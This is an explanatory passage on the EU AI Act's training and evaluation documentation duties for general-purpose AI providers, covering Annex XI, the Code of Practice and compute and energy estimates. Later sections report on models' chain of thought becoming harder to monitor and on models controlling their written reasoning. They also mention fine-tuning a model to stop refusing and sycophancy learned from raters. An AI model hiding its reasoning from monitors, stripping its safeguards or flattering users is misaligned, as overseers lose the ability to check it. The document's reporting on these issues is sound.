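# Training and evaluation documentation duties for general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act

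## What are these documentation duties, and who owes them?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its articles concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) covers the large models on which companies build such products. A company that develops one of these models must keep a file on how it trained and tested the model and give the file to the authorities if they ask. Companies with the most advanced models must also look for serious risks, reduce them and document how they did so.

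The European Commission, the EU's executive body, did not cover general-purpose AI models in its original proposal of 2021. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each drafted rules for them. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected and asked for codes of conduct instead of detailed law. The final Act combines both approaches. Chapter V states developers' binding duties in a few general sentences, and a voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail about what to document.

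### Which models and which companies

A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Models still in research or prototyping before release do not count. *Article 55*, an unofficial copy of that article on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes the full definition from Article 3(63) alongside the Act's other key terms.

The definition contains no number, so the European Commission supplied one in guidelines. According to the Commission's FAQ on the Act, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, typically takes about that much computation. The figure is only a guide, so the definition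 can exclude a narrow model above it and include a versatile model below it. The guidelines bind only the Commission, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time, in the course of business, for distribution or use in the EU. A free download counts, and so do some internal uses, for example where a company needs the model to deliver a service to customers in the EU.

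An employer that buys chatbot licences for its staff is not a provider, and a company that adapts somebody else's model usually isn't one either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that fine-tuning a model does not automatically bring the full set of duties. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats the modifying company as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

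The documentation duties depend on what counts as one model as well as on who provides it. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, even if the provider releases the results under different names. Pre-training is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. A release advertised as new may therefore legally be another version of a model the company already has on the market. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it is, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

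Providers of a smaller group of models have extra duties because those models pose systemic risk. The Act uses this term for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on those models. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model belongs to this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to compare, the Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models.

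The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the model is less capable than the leading ones. It cannot rely on its safeguards for this, because they reduce risk without changing the model's underlying capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

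The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises compliance with these duties. Legally, the Act's references to the AI Office are references to the Commission itself.

### Two layers of duty

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, lists four things a provider must do:

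- draw up technical documentation of the model and keep it up to date, covering training, testing and the results of evaluation, with at least the contents listed in Annex XI;
- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, with at least the contents listed in Annex XII;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
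- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The Commission can amend both annexes as technology develops, without Parliament and the Council passing a new law.

Article 55 adds a second set of duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

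These duties take up about half a page. Article 55 does not list tests, specify a format for the results, or set a level of risk at which a company must hold back a release. A provider could read "state of the art" loosely or strictly.

### The open-source exemption

Providers of some open models are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53, the technical documentation and the information for product builders. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights (the numbers that training produces) and information on its architecture and use. The Commission interprets the exemption as excluding models that the provider monetises. A provider outside the EU that meets these conditions also does not have to appoint a representative.

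The copyright policy and the public training summary remain compulsory because, according to the European Commission, open weights do not necessarily reveal what data went into a model. The same reasoning seems to apply to testing, since weights do not show which evaluations the developer ran or what it did about the results. Yet the Act does not require developers of smaller open models to document their testing.

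The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers must meet all the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

### The documents

The Act names only some of the required documentation. The rest comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) paraphrases each of the Code's commitments. A company that has signed the Code or one of its chapters is called a Signatory.

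| Document | Who owes it | How it reaches its readers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation: the file on a model with the Annex XI contents | Every provider, apart from those with exempt open-source models | On request from the AI Office or national authorities |
| Model Documentation Form: the Code's template for the information owed by all providers | Signatories of the Transparency chapter, with the same open-source exception | On request; companies building on the model can also ask for the parts meant for them |
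| Safety and Security Framework (Framework): how the company manages systemic risk across its models | Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter that have a model with systemic risk | The company sends it to the AI Office automatically |
| Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report): the risks, tests and safeguards of a particular model | The same Signatories | The company sends it to the AI Office automatically when it places the model on the market |
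| Public summary of training content | Every provider, open-source included | The company publishes it |
| Public summaries of the Framework and Model Reports | The same Signatories as for the Framework | The company publishes them where this is necessary to reduce risk |

As the right-hand column shows, the technical documentation that the Act requires stays with the company until an authority asks for it. The Framework and the Model Report, which signatories send to the AI Office without being asked and which contain most of the reasoning about risk, exist under those names only in the Code. A provider that has not signed the Code must still notify the Commission of a model above the threshold and report serious incidents, but no article of the Act requires it to submit either document by name. The European Commission has said that it expects "proactive reporting" from all providers of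 models with systemic risk, including those that comply by other means, but this describes how it intends to supervise and is weaker than a deadline in the law.

### How the Code came about

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice and lets it invite providers, national authorities, academics and civil society groups to take part. The Office called for participants on 30 July 2024. A public consultation drew 427 submissions, and close to 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that autumn. Independent experts appointed by the Commission chaired four working groups and wrote the text. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with the identification, technical mitigation and internal governance of systemic risk.

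Three drafts of the code of practice followed, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, each with written comments and separate workshops for model providers. *Article 56* set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final version appeared on 10 July, a little over three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

The Code of Practice has three chapters, written by different teams. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter, by far the most demanding, corresponds to Article 55 and is only for the few companies that have models with systemic risk. The European Commission states in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that it and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have found the Code adequate for showing compliance. The Commission plans to consider a formal update at least every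 two years.

Signatories also have a standing task force led by their supervisor, the AI Office. It met for the first time at the end of January 2026 to coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*).

### What signing does in law

Commentary on the Code sometimes describes Signatories as having a "presumption of conformity", a term from EU product law. Where it applies, the authority must assume that a company complies unless there are grounds to conclude otherwise.

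The text of the Act does not support that reading, because Article 53(4) treats codes and standards separately. Providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. The next sentence of the Article grants a presumption of conformity to providers that comply with harmonised standards, to the extent that those standards cover the duties in question. Article 55(2) repeats the arrangement for models with systemic risk. When the Code came out, the Commission had not yet asked for a standard on general-purpose models, so there was no standard that could give providers the presumption.

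The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its recital 41 confirms that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals are not operative provisions, but courts use them to interpret the provisions they introduce, and this one is consistent with the plain wording of Articles 53 and 55.

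Signing therefore gives a company a recognised way to argue that it complies. Even if a Signatory follows and documents every measure in the Safety and Security chapter, the AI Office could still conclude that the company's testing fell short of the state of the art under Article 55. If the company had followed a harmonised standard, the Office would first have to overcome a presumption of conformity.

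Signing still has considerable practical advantages. The European Commission promises Signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes would. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

A provider that does not sign the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". In practice, it has to describe what it does instead and argue that it is adequate. The Act does not specify how closely the alternative must match the Code. The Code is the only detailed account of adequate practice that the Commission has endorsed, so it will probably serve as the benchmark even for providers that did not sign it.

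### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies and organisations as Signatories of the Code. They include six large American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM) and two prominent European developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The other thirteen are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign, on 1 August 2025. The Commission's page gives no reason why the list is now shorter.

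A company on this list owes a Framework or a Model Report only if it has a model with systemic risk. Article 56 lets providers without such a model limit their commitment to the Article 53 duties.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did something the Act does not expressly foresee and signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission accepted this. xAI has thereby committed itself to the Framework and the Model Report, but not to the Model Documentation Form. It still owes the technical documentation under Article 53, and has to show by other means that its version is adequate. The same goes for its copyright policy.

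Bertuzzi reported when the first list came out that Meta had refused to sign the Code at all. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Wikipedia article, the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, and none of the four appears on the Commission's list. Several of these companies are known for releasing model weights, but this does not exempt any of their models with systemic risk from the documentation duties. Because the companies have not signed, the AI Office cannot count on receiving the Code's documents for those models.

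### Dates, and what the 2026 amendments changed

The duties in Chapter V began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission described the year between the first two dates as a time for technical exchanges and said it would treat Signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. After that year ended, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, who represents such providers, describes the requests from experience in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

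The European Commission counts all versions from one pre-training run as the same model. A version released today can therefore still benefit from the transition period if its provider placed an earlier version from that run on the market before August 2025. The Commission acknowledges this consequence. Missing documentation for a recent release therefore does not by itself prove a breach. Fewer new releases will qualify as companies move to newer pre-training runs, and the transition period ends in August 2027.

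The Digital Omnibus did not change the three dates, the four duties in Article 53 or the four in Article 55. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules are in Chapter III, and the delay does not apply to general-purpose models.

The Code's status did change for general-purpose models. Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a form of binding secondary legislation, giving it general validity across the EU. That might have turned a voluntary text into the only accepted route to compliance. The EU removed this power on the ground that codes have too little legal effect to need it. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, a leftover from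 the earlier procedure, but recital 41 clarifies that a code assessed as adequate is enough. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can still set common rules, which would bind providers whether or not they signed the code.

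## What must every provider record about how a model was trained?

*Annex XI* of the AI Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. Its first section applies to every provider without an open-source exemption, and its second adds items for models with systemic risk. The first section, which is less than a page long, requires a general description of the model and a more detailed account of how the provider developed it.

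The general description covers the model's intended tasks, the kinds of product that can include it, the acceptable use policy, the release date and the distribution methods. It also covers the licence, the input and output formats, the architecture (the basic design of the neural network) and the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). Companies publish most of this anyway, though several leading ones keep the parameter count secret.

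The detailed account has five parts:

- the instructions, infrastructure and tools that other companies need to build the model into their products;
- the design of the model and of the training process, including the training methods, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and what the model is designed to optimise for;
- the data for training, testing and validation: its type, origin, amount and main characteristics, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it, and any methods for detecting unsuitable sources and biases;
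- the computation used for training, the training time and other relevant details;
- the known or estimated energy consumption.

The part on design requires the most explanation of a company's reasoning, because the provider must record its main choices and why it made them. "What the model is designed to optimise for" refers to the numerical target that training pushes the model towards. That target usually changes during training. A language model first learns to predict the next word, and is later rewarded for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. An account of pre-training alone would therefore omit the phases that most shape the model's behaviour, although the Annex names alignment and fine-tuning only in the section on systemic risk.

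The same item also covers "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". "Parameters" here probably means the settings that developers choose, such as the size of the network or the learning rate, because no developer can explain what each of several hundred billion learned parameters does.

### How much detail is appropriate

The documentation must contain "at least" these items, but only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The Act provides no scale for applying this qualifier. The most natural reading is that every item must appear, but the level of detail can vary. A paragraph on data selection could be enough for a small model with modest abilities but too little for one of the most capable models in the world.

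Size and risk are separate criteria, so a small model does not always justify a short file. A provider that trained a small model mainly on virology papers, for example, would have good reason to describe in detail how it selected that data. The words "at least" count against leaving out any item entirely, although a provider might argue that some items are not appropriate for its model.

Companies that sign the Code's Transparency chapter give up most of this flexibility. Signatories commit to documenting at least all the information in the Model Documentation Form by the time they place a model on the market (Future of Life Institute, *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of the text). They may use their own format, but they may not omit items because a model is small. The qualifier therefore matters most to providers that have not signed the chapter, such as Meta and xAI.

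### The Model Documentation Form

The *Model Documentation Form* has about three dozen fields. Most cover the items that Annex XI requires of every provider or the Annex XII information for companies that build products on the model. A few go beyond both annexes, such as the field for evidence of the model's authenticity (for example, a secure hash, a digital fingerprint of a file).

| Item in Annex XI | Fields in the Form | Expected answer |
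|---|---|---|
| General description | Name, dates, licence, distribution, acceptable use policy, architecture, inputs and outputs, size, intended uses, suitable products | Mostly links, dates, tick boxes and figures; 20 words on architecture, 200 on uses, up to 300 on products |
| Means of integration | Technical means, hardware, software | 100 words each |
| Design and training process | Model design, training process, decision rationale | 100, 400 and 200 words |
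| Data | Type, origin, selection, amount, characteristics, curation, unsuitable sources, biases | Tick boxes for type and origin, a figure for the amount, and 200 to 400 words on each of the rest |
| Computation and time | Training time, amount of computation, method of measurement | Figures, and a description of the method |
| Energy | Energy for training, method of measurement, computation for running the model | Figures, 100 words on the energy method, and the task and hardware behind the running figure |

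The Form's recommended word counts add up to about 3,000 words of prose, including 1,400 on data and 600 on the training process and the reasons for it. That is short for a project that may have occupied hundreds of people for a year. The Form's sample description of a training process gives only two steps, in which the model learns to predict the next word from a large body of text and the developer then trains it on a dataset of human preferences. An official would learn the order of the main phases from such an answer but could not reconstruct or assess any of them. Signatories have also committed to giving the AI Office more information if it needs it for its work.

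The provider records where its data came from by ticking boxes for web crawling, private datasets obtained from third parties, user data, publicly available datasets, data collected by other means, and synthetic data (data that a model generated) that is not publicly accessible. The form has no field for proportions, so a company that took one percent of its data from users' conversations would tick the same box as one that took half. The longer answers on selection and scope could show the difference, but the instructions for them do not require proportions or a list of datasets.

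The answer on unsuitable sources can run to 400 words, the same length as the answer on the whole training process. It covers methods for finding illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data whose use would be unlawful. The provider describes the methods it used, "if any". The duty here is to keep a record, so a company that filtered nothing could complete the field truthfully by saying so.

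The Form has no field for test results. Article 53(1)(a) requires every provider's documentation to include the testing process and the results of evaluation, but for testing, the part of Annex XI that applies to every provider lists only the data used. A provider who fills in the whole Form for a smaller model may therefore not meet the wording of the Article.

### Working out computation, time and energy

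To illustrate the numerical fields, suppose a company trains a model with 8×10^11 (800 billion) parameters on 1.5×10^13 (15 trillion) tokens, which are words or parts of words. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each token passes through only some of the network's components, so 2×10^11 (200 billion) parameters are active per token.

For standard large language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide an approximation that researchers usually write as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is made up of roughly two operations per parameter to process a token, a multiplication and an addition, and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The formula is for dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. For a mixture-of-experts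 model, the active parameters are the sensible choice for N:

6 × (2×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 1.8×10^25 operations

This calculation leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of very long texts. The result is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

Training time depends on the chips. In one example, the Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Chips don't sustain their peak speed during training because they spend part of the time waiting for data and other chips. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak, the training takes 4.5×10^10 chip-seconds, or 12.5 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 52 days. At the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in its example, the total falls to about 10 million chip-hours.

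If each chip draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the training uses 12.5 million kilowatt-hours of energy, or 12.5 gigawatt-hours. A company that counted only the chips, at 700 watts each, would report 8.75 gigawatt-hours for the same training run. The company could enter either figure on the Form as long as it described its method. If a cloud or hardware supplier withholds the information needed for an estimate, the company can enter "N/A" and state what information is missing.

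The *Model Documentation Form* requires both a precise and a coarser answer for several quantities. The AI Office can request the precise answer, and national authorities get the coarser one. For model size, companies building products also get the coarser answer.

| Quantity | Precise answer | Coarser answer | Entries for the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | 8.0×10^11; 500 billion to 1 trillion |
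| Training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | 1.5×10^13 tokens; 2×10^13 tokens |
| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days, to one significant figure | One of four ranges | 5×10^1 days and 5×10^5 H100-days; 1 to 3 months |
| Computation for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | 1.8×10^25; 10^25 operations |
| Energy for training | Two significant figures | None | 1.3×10^4 megawatt-hours |
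| Computation for running the model | Two significant figures | None | 4.0×10^16 operations to generate 100,000 tokens |

These entries allow a rough check. Half a million H100-days at peak speed would amount to about 4.3×10^25 operations, so a reported 1.8×10^25 implies that the chips ran at 42% of their peak, which is plausible. A check based on parameter count can go wrong because the Form has a field for total parameters but none for active ones. Unless the company explained the difference in its description of the method, a reader might put the total of 8×10^11 into the formula and get 7.2×10^25, which is four times too high.

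The last row of the table is the Form's only information on what the model consumes after training. The provider chooses the task and hardware for this measurement and does not have to estimate the energy the model uses in service, which for a popular model could exceed the energy used to train it.

### What counts as training computation

The calculation so far covers only pre-training. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the European Commission counts cumulative computation, which generally means all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100. If it starts from existing weights or merges several models, it also has to count the computation that produced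 them.

Several costs stay out of the total:

- evaluations and red-teaming, because they measure the model without improving it;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something;
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the company uses to train a smaller one, a technique known as distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers;
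- repeated calculations that save memory.

Neither list names reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Most of the compute it uses clearly counts toward the total, because the guidelines include any computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Generating the attempts also contributes to the model's capabilities, and it closely resembles generating private synthetic data. The guidelines expressly exclude only the training of the reward model. The Commission has not said whether to include the compute used to run that model to score the attempts, but under the general rule it would probably count.

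These additions can change the figure noticeably. Suppose the company in the example generates 10^12 tokens of private synthetic data with a model of the same size. This takes 4×10^23 operations, at two per active parameter for each token. It then generates 2×10^12 tokens of attempts during reinforcement learning and trains on all of them, which takes another 3.2×10^24 operations. The total rises from 1.8×10^25 to about 2.2×10^25.

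Providers may use any estimation method that they believe to be accurate within 30%, and are expected to document their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. The margin is so wide that the second significant figure on the Form means little. It matters most near the threshold, where a company could report 8×10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was just over 10^25. But the margin is meant to cover honest uncertainty, so a company that knew how much compute its reinforcement learning used could not omit that amount just because the error would be under 30%.

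For a model without systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower definition that counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. This excludes the computation used to generate synthetic data. Two companies that trained similar models in similar ways could therefore document different totals if one model was just above the threshold and the other well below it.

Computation is also a loose guide to a model's size. One of the Commission's anonymous examples is a language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which took 1.3×10^23 operations to train. Another, larger model in the examples, with 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5×10^22 operations, which is below the 10^23 guideline for general-purpose models.

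### When another company modifies the model

The same arithmetic helps determine when a company that adapts somebody else's model must produce its own documentation. The European Commission considers the adapting company a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the adaptation indicates such a change. For the invented model, a third of the pre-training figure is 6×10^24 operations, or the compute needed to train it on another five trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large and described the rule as mainly "forward-looking".

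If a company adapting a model neither knows nor can estimate how much computation went into the original, it becomes a provider when its own changes use more than a third of 10^25 operations for an original with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other. This limit can be far stricter than the one that applies when the amount is known. For an original with systemic risk that took 3×10^26 operations, the limit would fall from 10^26 to about 3.3×10^24, thirty times lower.

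The rule can miss dangerous modifications that use little computation. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the original computation, so under the rule of thumb, whoever does this owes no documentation. The underlying test of a significant change in systemic risk could still apply, since the Commission calls its figure only "indicative", but the Commission has given no example of a small modification that would qualify.

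A company that becomes a provider by modifying another company's model has to document only its modification, including any new training data. On the Form, it names the original model under "model dependencies". Its copyright policy and public training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modified model counts as having it too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

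When the original provider, or someone acting for it, trains the model further, the provider only has to update the existing documentation. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, it can be unclear whether the customer or the provider made the modification. The Commission decides case by case and regards control over the weights as an important factor.

### Keeping the file current, and changing the list

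The provider has to keep the documentation up to date while it develops the model or keeps it in use. Under the Transparency chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, Signatories update the documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and keep earlier editions until ten years after the model reached the market. They also check the information for quality and protect it against unintended alteration. A provider cannot wait for a request before drafting the documentation, and Mätzler infers from the AI Office's first requests for information that the Office expected companies to have done so already.

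The Commission can amend Annexes XI and XII under Article 53(6) by adopting a delegated act, a binding measure that Parliament or the Council can block. Under Article 53(5), it can also set measurement and calculation methods, particularly for computation and energy, so that documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable". According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, both powers last for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

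The Commission has not amended Annex XI, and the legislators did not change it when they revised the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no changes to the Annex. The Commission does not appear to have adopted binding rules on measurement either. It could use these powers to require a count of active parameters, separate figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning, or a standard way of including cooling in the energy total. For now, the 30% margin and the list of exclusions are only guidance, and a provider that measures differently has to explain its method and persuade the AI Office to accept it.

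## How much must developers disclose about alignment training?

After pre-training, a model can continue almost any text, helpful or harmful. Alignment training then shapes what the model tends to do, such as following instructions, telling the truth and refusing certain requests. The developer typically trains the model on example answers, has it generate its own, has people or another model score them, and then trains the model to give more answers like those that scored well.

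### The wording of Annex XI

Section 1 of Annex XI to the AI Act requires providers to describe what the model is "designed to optimise for". In the usual technical sense, this means the score that training increases, but a provider could take it to mean the behaviour the company wants. These can differ, for example when a company wants truthful answers but trains on the approval of paid raters, who sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The wording supports both readings, since "designed" suggests intention and "optimise" suggests the score. A provider that wrote only "helpful and honest answers" could argue that it had complied, though an engineer would want to know who scored the answers and on what instructions. Because the same item covers training methods and the reasons for key choices, a file that left out the scoring altogether would probably be incomplete.

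Section 2, on models with systemic risk, is hard to parse where it deals with alignment. Point 2 begins with "where applicable" and calls for a detailed account of the company's measures for adversarial testing, whether its own staff or outsiders do the testing. After a comma come the words "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". The list has no "and", so a reader cannot tell which earlier words "model adaptations" depends on. The provider might have to describe:

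- the adaptations themselves, meaning what it changed in the model, by what method and with what data;
- the measures for conducting adaptations, such as the procedures, tools and staff behind its alignment training;
- only those adaptations that belong to adversarial testing, for example a copy of the model that it trained not to refuse, so that testers could see its full abilities.

Suppose a company trains a model on human ratings, hires testers who find a way around its refusals, and trains it again to block that workaround. If the company must describe the adaptations themselves, it would have to cover both rounds of training. If it must describe only the measures put in place for them, it might cover the rating team and its software without explaining what the raters were told to prefer. If it must describe only adaptations connected with testing, it could leave out the ratings, which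 probably shaped the model's behaviour more than anything else.

The least convincing interpretation limits the duty to testing. Alignment is not a kind of test, and the drafters had little reason to name it if they meant only test copies. Article 53(1)(a) also requires the file to cover the training process. The choice between the other two interpretations matters less in practice, since a company can hardly explain in detail how it conducted fine-tuning without describing the fine-tuning itself. The Court of Justice has not ruled on what the sentence means.

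"Where applicable" most naturally means that a provider must describe alignment training only if it did any. The condition makes little difference for adversarial testing, because Article 55 requires such testing for every model with systemic risk. No article requires alignment training by name, so a company that released a powerful model without any could lawfully have nothing to describe under this item, although it would struggle to show that it had mitigated the model's risks.

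The rest of the Annex is evidence against reading "where applicable" as "where the provider considers it relevant". The qualifier about a model's size and risk profile appears only in Section 1, so the drafters gave providers discretion over detail there but not in the requirements for the most capable models.

### What Signatories send in the Model Report

For the Model Report, Measure 7.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires only a "high-level description" of how the Signatory developed the model, including its training method and data, and of how the model differs from the Signatory's other models on the market. The measure does not use the word "detailed", which appears in Annex XI.

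Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the public report on its leading model of October 2026, gives a rough idea of how much of such a report covers training. The section on model training starts on page 8 and the next section starts on page 9. The assessment of loss of control starts on page 63. The public report may differ from what Google sent to the AI Office, but about a page on training would fit the wording of Measure 7.1.

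The same measure is more exacting about how the company intends the model to behave. The Model Report must include what developers often call a model specification, with:

- the principles that the model should follow;
- how it should prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions;
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions;
- the system prompt, which is the set of instructions and background information that the model receives before a user's first message.

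A link is enough, so a company that already publishes such a document has little extra to write. xAI, which signed only this chapter of the Code, must also provide the specification.

A specification is limited as evidence about training because it describes aims. A company could back a rule against deceiving users with months of training or with one line in the system prompt, and the Code does not require the company to connect each principle to the training meant to instil it. However, officials do get a standard that the company wrote itself, and if tests show the model breaking it, they can ask the company why.

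Measure 7.1 also covers how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Those last uses matter for alignment because a model that scores another model's answers can pass on its own faults.

Under Measure 7.3, point 4, the company also describes, again at a high level, the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. It describes how future versions and more advanced models may differ in what they can do and tend to do, and which new safety measures it plans for them. The AI Office could therefore learn in advance that a company meant to replace human raters with a model, for instance. The plans do not bind the company, as the Code's recitals treat information about future developments as subject to change. Because the item on techniques concerns further work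 on the existing model, the company does not have to describe the training methods for a successor trained from scratch, only the expected differences and new safeguards.

### Reasoning that humans can read less well

Under Measure 7.5, a Model Report must contain the information the AI Office needs to understand whether the model materially changes the systemic risk landscape. The European Commission gives four examples: scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving capabilities, architectures that materially advance the state of the art, techniques that make it easier to spread training over many sites, and information about whether mitigations work, such as a chain of thought that has become harder for humans to read. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, and companies monitor it for signs that an AI agent is about to do something unauthorised.

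OpenAI's Astra model raised this issue in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the model's architecture leaves part of its reasoning outside natural language, while OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, wrote that the Code requires developers to report to the AI Office on how well humans can monitor a model's reasoning. That is right where a loss of legibility materially changes the risk, but the Code does not define a measure of legibility or require regular measurement. A company that believes its model's reasoning is still legible enough could therefore conclude in good faith that it has nothing to report.

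The legibility of a model's reasoning also depends on training choices that the Model Report covers only at a high level. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two rough indicators of monitorability, which were how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control the content of its written reasoning. Models that had learned to predict text better, and models with certain architectural changes, did better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The study concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. Britain's AI Security Institute has seen a similar trend in its own pre-release testing, and its *How AI systems are becoming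 harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

A company could therefore truthfully write that it used reinforcement learning and synthetic data, yet barely help an official judge whether the model's reasoning is still informative. The official would also need to know how much of each the company used and what the training rewarded.

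Companies also cannot report a property that nobody has measured yet. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the LessWrong forum, noted that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling its chain of thought. This was discovered only after the model's release, because the benchmark for it did not exist before then.

### The detailed file, and what is missing from it

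Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep a more detailed file for at least ten years after release and give it to the AI Office on request. The file covers the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, model evaluations and safety mitigations. This list is close to the one in Section 2 of Annex XI, except that the Code has safety mitigations where the Annex has "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".

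The change could narrow the duty. Measure 5.1 lists changing a model's behaviour "in the interests of safety" as an example of a mitigation, and mentions training it to refuse certain requests. Training for helpfulness or a pleasant tone does not obviously qualify, yet it can also affect safety. If raters reward agreement, the model may learn to tell users what they want to hear. A Signatory that documented only its refusal training might satisfy Measure 10.1 but not the Annex, which covers alignment and fine-tuning whatever their purpose.

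| Subject | What the provider owes | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Training target, methods and reasons for key choices | Detail, adjusted to the model's size and risk | Annex XI, Section 1, point 2(b) |
| Alignment and fine-tuning of a model with systemic risk | Detail "where applicable", with unclear scope | Annex XI, Section 2, point 2 |
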